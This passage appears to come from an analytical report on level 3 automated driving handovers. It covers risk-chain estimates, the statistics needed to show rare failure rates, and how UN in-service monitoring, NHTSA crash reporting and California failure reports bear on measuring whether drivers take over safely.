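A driver who responds wrongly can be more dangerous than one who doesn't respond at all, because turning the wheel may switch off both the system and its fallback. Suppose 100 of 10,000 handovers go wrong. In 80 of them the driver does nothing, and the fallback fails one time in 1,000. In the other 20 the driver's action deactivates the system and leads to harm one time in 20. The expected number of harmful events is 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, or 54 per million hours. Almost all of that risk comes from the 20 wrong responses, so a log that records all 100 cases as "failed takeover" would hide the main problem.

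The chain leaves out crashes in which the system never recognised a problem and never issued a request. Those need a separate estimate.

### The statistics of rare failures

In the first estimate, one handover in 100,000 ends in harm (0.01 × 0.001). Testing that figure directly takes a lot of handovers.

If each handover has the same chance *p* of ending in harm, and the handovers are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* handovers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 handovers with no harm.

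At one handover every two hours, observing 300,000 handovers takes 600,000 hours of automated driving. If each car used the system for an hour a day, 10,000 cars would need 60 days and 1,000 cars would need 600. Any harmful event would increase the number of hours required.

| Harmful events seen | 95% upper bound | Handovers needed to show less than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
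| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |

A system that is safer than required can easily miss the target. If it caused harm in one of every 200,000 handovers, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 handovers without a harmful event.

Testing the parts of the chain separately takes about 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. About 300 handovers without an inadequate response are enough to show that drivers fail less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 fallback manoeuvres without a failure are enough to show that the fallback fails less than once in 1,000. However, the saving depends on driver and fallback failures being independent, and rain can make them dependent. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by testing the fallback in situations where real drivers failed.

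#### Clustering by driver

Three hundred handovers from ten people are much weaker evidence than 300 handovers from 300 people. Suppose each of ten drivers completes 30 handovers and none fails. With only ten people in the sample, up to 26% of all drivers could belong to a type that the sample missed, such as people who habitually doze off. If those drivers failed at one handover in five, the overall failure rate could be about 5%, not the 1% that the 3/*n* rule gives.

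The 1% bound would hold with one handover from each of 300 randomly chosen drivers. Analysts with uneven data should treat the driver as the unit of analysis, as Wang and Zhou did. Even then, the first buyers of an expensive level 3 car may differ from those who buy it used.

#### Software changes

Chapman argues that a single assessment before sale is unsuitable for automated vehicles, partly because software and map updates can drastically change their safety. Updates also leave less evidence about each version. If a fleet collects 300,000 harmless handovers over four software versions, the current version may account for only 75,000 of them. Those 75,000 alone show a rate of harm below four in 100,000.

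A manufacturer can reasonably pool handover data from different software versions if the changes between them don't affect handovers. Adding a parking feature probably doesn't affect them, but making the takeover warning quieter does. It is harder to argue that a change leaves handovers unaffected in "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Retraining the model to handle roundabouts, for example, might also change when it issues a takeover request on a motorway. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about such systems in October 2026, including limited visibility into their decisions and difficulty reproducing their behaviour.

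#### Why successful handovers matter

Twenty failed handovers would be alarming among 10,000 and much less so among ten million. Crash records supply the 20 but not the total.

Finding the causes of failed handovers also requires data on successful ones. Suppose the driver was holding a phone in 20 of 50 failed handovers, or 40%. If drivers also held a phone in 40% of successful handovers, phones made no apparent difference. If they held one in only 10% of successful handovers, the odds of failure were six times as high with a phone in hand.

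The manufacturer could count every successful handover but save the full signals for only a random one in 100. Chapman notes that aviation, shipping and rail rules already require continuous recording.

### In-service monitoring under the 2026 UN rules

The global rules do not set a permitted rate, whether five in a million or any other. The draft of GTR 26 set no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The general standard requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

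The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The risk chain could be one of the arguments, with handover records as the evidence for each number.

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Monitoring therefore has to catch any errors in the safety case. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established GTR 26 by consensus that June, and three countries abstained (GlobalAutoRegs).

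#### What manufacturers must report

According to Sidley, manufacturers must monitor their systems in use, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the findings to refine their list of hazards. The guidance document contains reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences".

GlobalAutoRegs lists the system's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when needed as one reportable occurrence. If a driver sleeps through a takeover request and the car stops safely on the shoulder, that item doesn't apply, because the fallback worked. With the values in the risk chain, the fallback would make 999 of every 1,000 driver failures harmless, and the item would miss all 999. Those cases are the best available evidence about drivers, so manufacturers should at least report how many there were.

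The reporting rules also need correcting. In October, the UK listed problems including an illogical definition of "critical occurrence", undefined units and templates that classify damage in conflicting ways, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until governments fix these, two manufacturers could report different numbers for the same events. A new UN workshop on implementation, which first met on 15 October, lets governments and industry compare interpretations and propose amendments (GlobalAutoRegs).

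Reporting an occurrence doesn't oblige the manufacturer to change the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance in May that would require manufacturers to analyse every occurrence, but would let them decide that no corrective action was needed, or close a case without implementing every action they had identified. This is sensible, because a louder warning added after one unusual event might annoy thousands of drivers so much that they ignore it. But the manufacturer should record its reasons, so that a regulator can reconsider the decision if the event happens again.

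#### The Commission's October proposals

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to the monitoring rules for the next phase of the UN work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they include:

- objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence
- thresholds for the change in speed during a collision, for every type of vehicle covered
- longer reporting templates and confidentiality rules for shared data
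- indicators that give warning before a crash
- explicit links from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval
- a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet

The recovery plan covers the risk of many cars failing at once, which the hourly average does not show. If an update silenced the takeover warning in 10,000 cars overnight, their failures would no longer be independent, and years of good handovers would offer no protection. The link to a review of the approval matters most for handovers, because evidence from the road could then overturn an assumption about drivers that an authority had already accepted.

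### Leading indicators

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, which count harm after it has happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses, tend to come before harm. According to Chapman, lagging indicators rarely raise false alarms but are too infrequent for good statistics, while leading indicators cover many more risky situations but include harmless ones. Chapman strongly recommends using both.

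Besides near misses, Chapman's leading measures include breaches of traffic rules, unusual braking or swerving, uncertain detection of objects, complaints from passengers or other road users, and warnings from the vehicle. One example is when a car prepares its brakes for an emergency stop but then doesn't need them.

The monitoring dataset also covers interruptions to automated driving, including unplanned exits from the operational design domain, overrides and the start of a fallback manoeuvre. Chapman wants separate triggers for the exit and the fallback so that analysts can measure the delay between them. In a level 3 car, that delay would be the time the system spent driving outside its design conditions while waiting for a person to take over.

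The share of handover requests that drivers answer only after the warning escalates would be a useful leading indicator. Suppose this share is 1% and a new warning sound reduces it to 0.7%. In 10,000 handovers with each sound, the manufacturer would expect 100 late responses with the old sound and 70 with the new one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50. If harmful events occurred once in 100,000 handovers, the manufacturer would need ten million handovers with each sound to see the same proportional improvement in them.

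Late responses are a useful indicator only if they rise and fall with the harm. The new sound might alert daydreaming drivers sooner but do nothing for those who are asleep. Late responses would then fall by almost a third while the most dangerous failures continued at the same rate. A manufacturer should therefore check periodically that drivers with more late responses also have more outright failures.

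#### The Commission's test on crash data

The Commission's research on SHRP2, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, tested leading indicators as well as recording triggers. GlobalAutoRegs gives scores of 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision, both from cars that people were driving.

They don't show that either measure can distinguish a good handover from a bad one. SHRP2 predates level 3 cars, so it contains no level 3 takeover requests and no drivers who had been allowed to stop watching the road. If a driver sleeps through a request on an empty motorway, the distance to the next vehicle stays large even though the handover has failed.

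The two scores also concern only crashes, although a leading indicator is supposed to catch near misses. They don't show whether a fleet with more short gaps will later have more crashes. Chapman also notes that insurers have linked harsh braking and similar behaviour to risk in human drivers, but that the link may not hold for automated vehicles because they drive differently. The Commission plans to extend its analysis to more datasets and to collect field data, and it should include handover records.

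### US crash reporting

A crash triggers US federal reporting. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, applies to the manufacturers and operators the agency names. It treats level 3 as an automated driving system, so more crashes are reportable at level 3 than at level 2.

| Deadline | Crashes to report for levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital; any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an airbag deploys; a vehicle needs towing |
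| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A rejected attempt to switch the system on during that time also counts. In the example crash, the driver's steering deactivated the system 9.1 seconds before impact, so the manufacturer would have to report the crash if it met one of the damage or injury criteria.

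Thirty seconds is a good choice for handovers because it also covers the 15 seconds or more that drivers' gaze can take to recover. But a crash within 30 seconds of a handover wasn't necessarily caused by it. For example, a driver might take over perfectly and be hit from behind 25 seconds later.

The rule can also miss the consequences of a failed handover. Suppose nobody responds, the car stops in a live lane, and the system switches off at standstill. If a lorry hits the car 40 seconds later, the crash falls outside the 30-second window. The rule can miss minor collisions too, because NHTSA designed the damage criteria to exclude many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary car.

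In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (May 2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form after receiving 14 comments. It declined to add near misses and successful automated interventions because they would increase the burden on companies, which it estimates at 19,208 hours a year. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. The order can serve that purpose well, since a single report of a car that gave no warning may be enough to start an investigation. But it can't show how often handovers fail, because companies don't have to report how many took place.

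Part of the industry is wary of wider reporting. CTA (2026), a technology trade group, urged NHTSA to consider whether the in-service monitoring in the UN draft was feasible and how much it would improve safety.

California collects reports of system failures as well as crashes. Companies use California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) to record the date, time and causes of each failure, including failures in privately owned cars. The nine cause codes include software, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. None describes what the person in the driving seat did, so the form could help estimate how often failures make a handover necessary, but not how well drivers handle it.

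### Using the records to change the design

Handover records should lead to different changes depending on how drivers fail.

| Pattern in the records | Change to consider | Risk of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers act correctly but late | Issue the request earlier, or slow the car while waiting | Drivers may dismiss very early requests |
| Drivers don't look up until the warning escalates | Add sound or vibration, escalate sooner, suspend films | More irritation and reflex responses |
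| Failures cluster in rain, at night or at high speed | Narrow the operating limits | More handovers at the new limits |
| Drivers are asleep, or act promptly but wrongly | Stop relying on the driver in those situations | The fallback has to be much more reliable |

Some of the warning changes may become mandatory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the October proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC would require more than one kind of signal throughout the deactivation procedure, and stronger warnings if the driver isn't re-engaging as expected. The car would also have to suspend any entertainment it permits only during automated driving.

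Changing the operating limits can have a much larger effect. In the table of ordinary and difficult conditions, the difficult tenth of handovers accounts for 99% of the double failures. Excluding those conditions could remove nearly all the risk, but only if the limit takes effect before they begin. A system that requests a takeover when heavy rain starts creates a handover in heavy rain. It could instead use a weather forecast to refuse activation or to request a takeover while the road is still dry.

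Some failures will remain whatever the warning or time budget. Hua and colleagues argue that developers should include foreseeable misuse, such as sleeping, in the design and safety assessment. The manufacturer therefore can't dismiss a sleeping driver as a rule-breaker. If 50 of 100,000 drivers sleep through every warning, the fallback must handle all 50.

After any of these changes, the count of harmless handovers must restart for the part of the system that changed. Leading indicators can show within weeks whether the change is working, well before there are enough handovers to confirm that harm has become rarer.

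### Whether anyone can show that level 3 is safe

A manufacturer can make a good case that level 3 is safe because the driver is only one of several protections. Regulation 157 requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent and to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. In a motorway jam at 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops within 35 metres, and the traffic behind it is slow too. If an unanswered request seldom leads to harm, drivers don't have to respond very reliably for the system to be safe.

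Handovers are frequent enough to measure. A fleet of 10,000 cars could supply 300,000 handovers in two months, and the manufacturer could use them to correct its estimates, change the warnings or withdraw the system from roads where drivers struggle to take over. The legal standard is a competent and careful human driver, so the system does not have to be perfect. Handovers add some risk, but the system may remove more by avoiding human errors during the rest of the journey.

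One objection is that few of those 300,000 handovers may have been urgent. If one in 1,000 was, the fleet has recorded only 300 urgent handovers. Even if none of them ended in harm, the true rate of harm in urgent handovers could be as high as 1%. That is tolerable while urgent handovers remain rare. But if the manufacturer extends the system to roads where one handover in 100 is urgent, the same data would be consistent with up to ten harmful events per 100,000 handovers, ten times the target. Simulators can supply more urgent cases, but they don't reproduce the fear, boredom and months of habit that affect drivers on real roads.

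Drivers also adapt to the system. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* argues that people naturally become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that they are notoriously bad at passive supervision. It concerns level 2, so the argument applies only partly to level 3 drivers, who don't have to supervise. But a system that works flawlessly for a year still gives its owner good reason to stop expecting a request to take over. The 1% failure rate that a manufacturer measures in new owners may not hold in their third year.

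Hua and colleagues add that drivers often don't stay alert or understand the system as they are assumed to. They also cite a 2019 Dutch Safety Board warning about drivers who overestimate such systems, and about systems that people can activate in situations the technology can't handle. Because there is no agreed threshold for a safe takeover, the manufacturer largely decides what counts as an adequate response.

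The objections are strongest where safety depends on a person reacting well in an emergency. No fleet is likely to record enough emergency handovers before its software, drivers or roads change. For routine handovers, such as those at the end of a motorway, the evidence can be good enough to judge safety.

A manufacturer could therefore count on drivers only in routine handovers and assume in its safety case that nobody responds to urgent ones. In the original example, if one handover in 1,000 is urgent and the fallback fails one time in 1,000, urgent handovers would add only one harmful event per million handovers to the existing ten. The manufacturer would have to show that the fallback works that well in emergencies, and that a driver who grabs the wheel can't make matters worse by switching it off. Showing that the fallback is reliable enough would take about 3,000 realistic emergency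 tests without a failure, none of which would need a driver.
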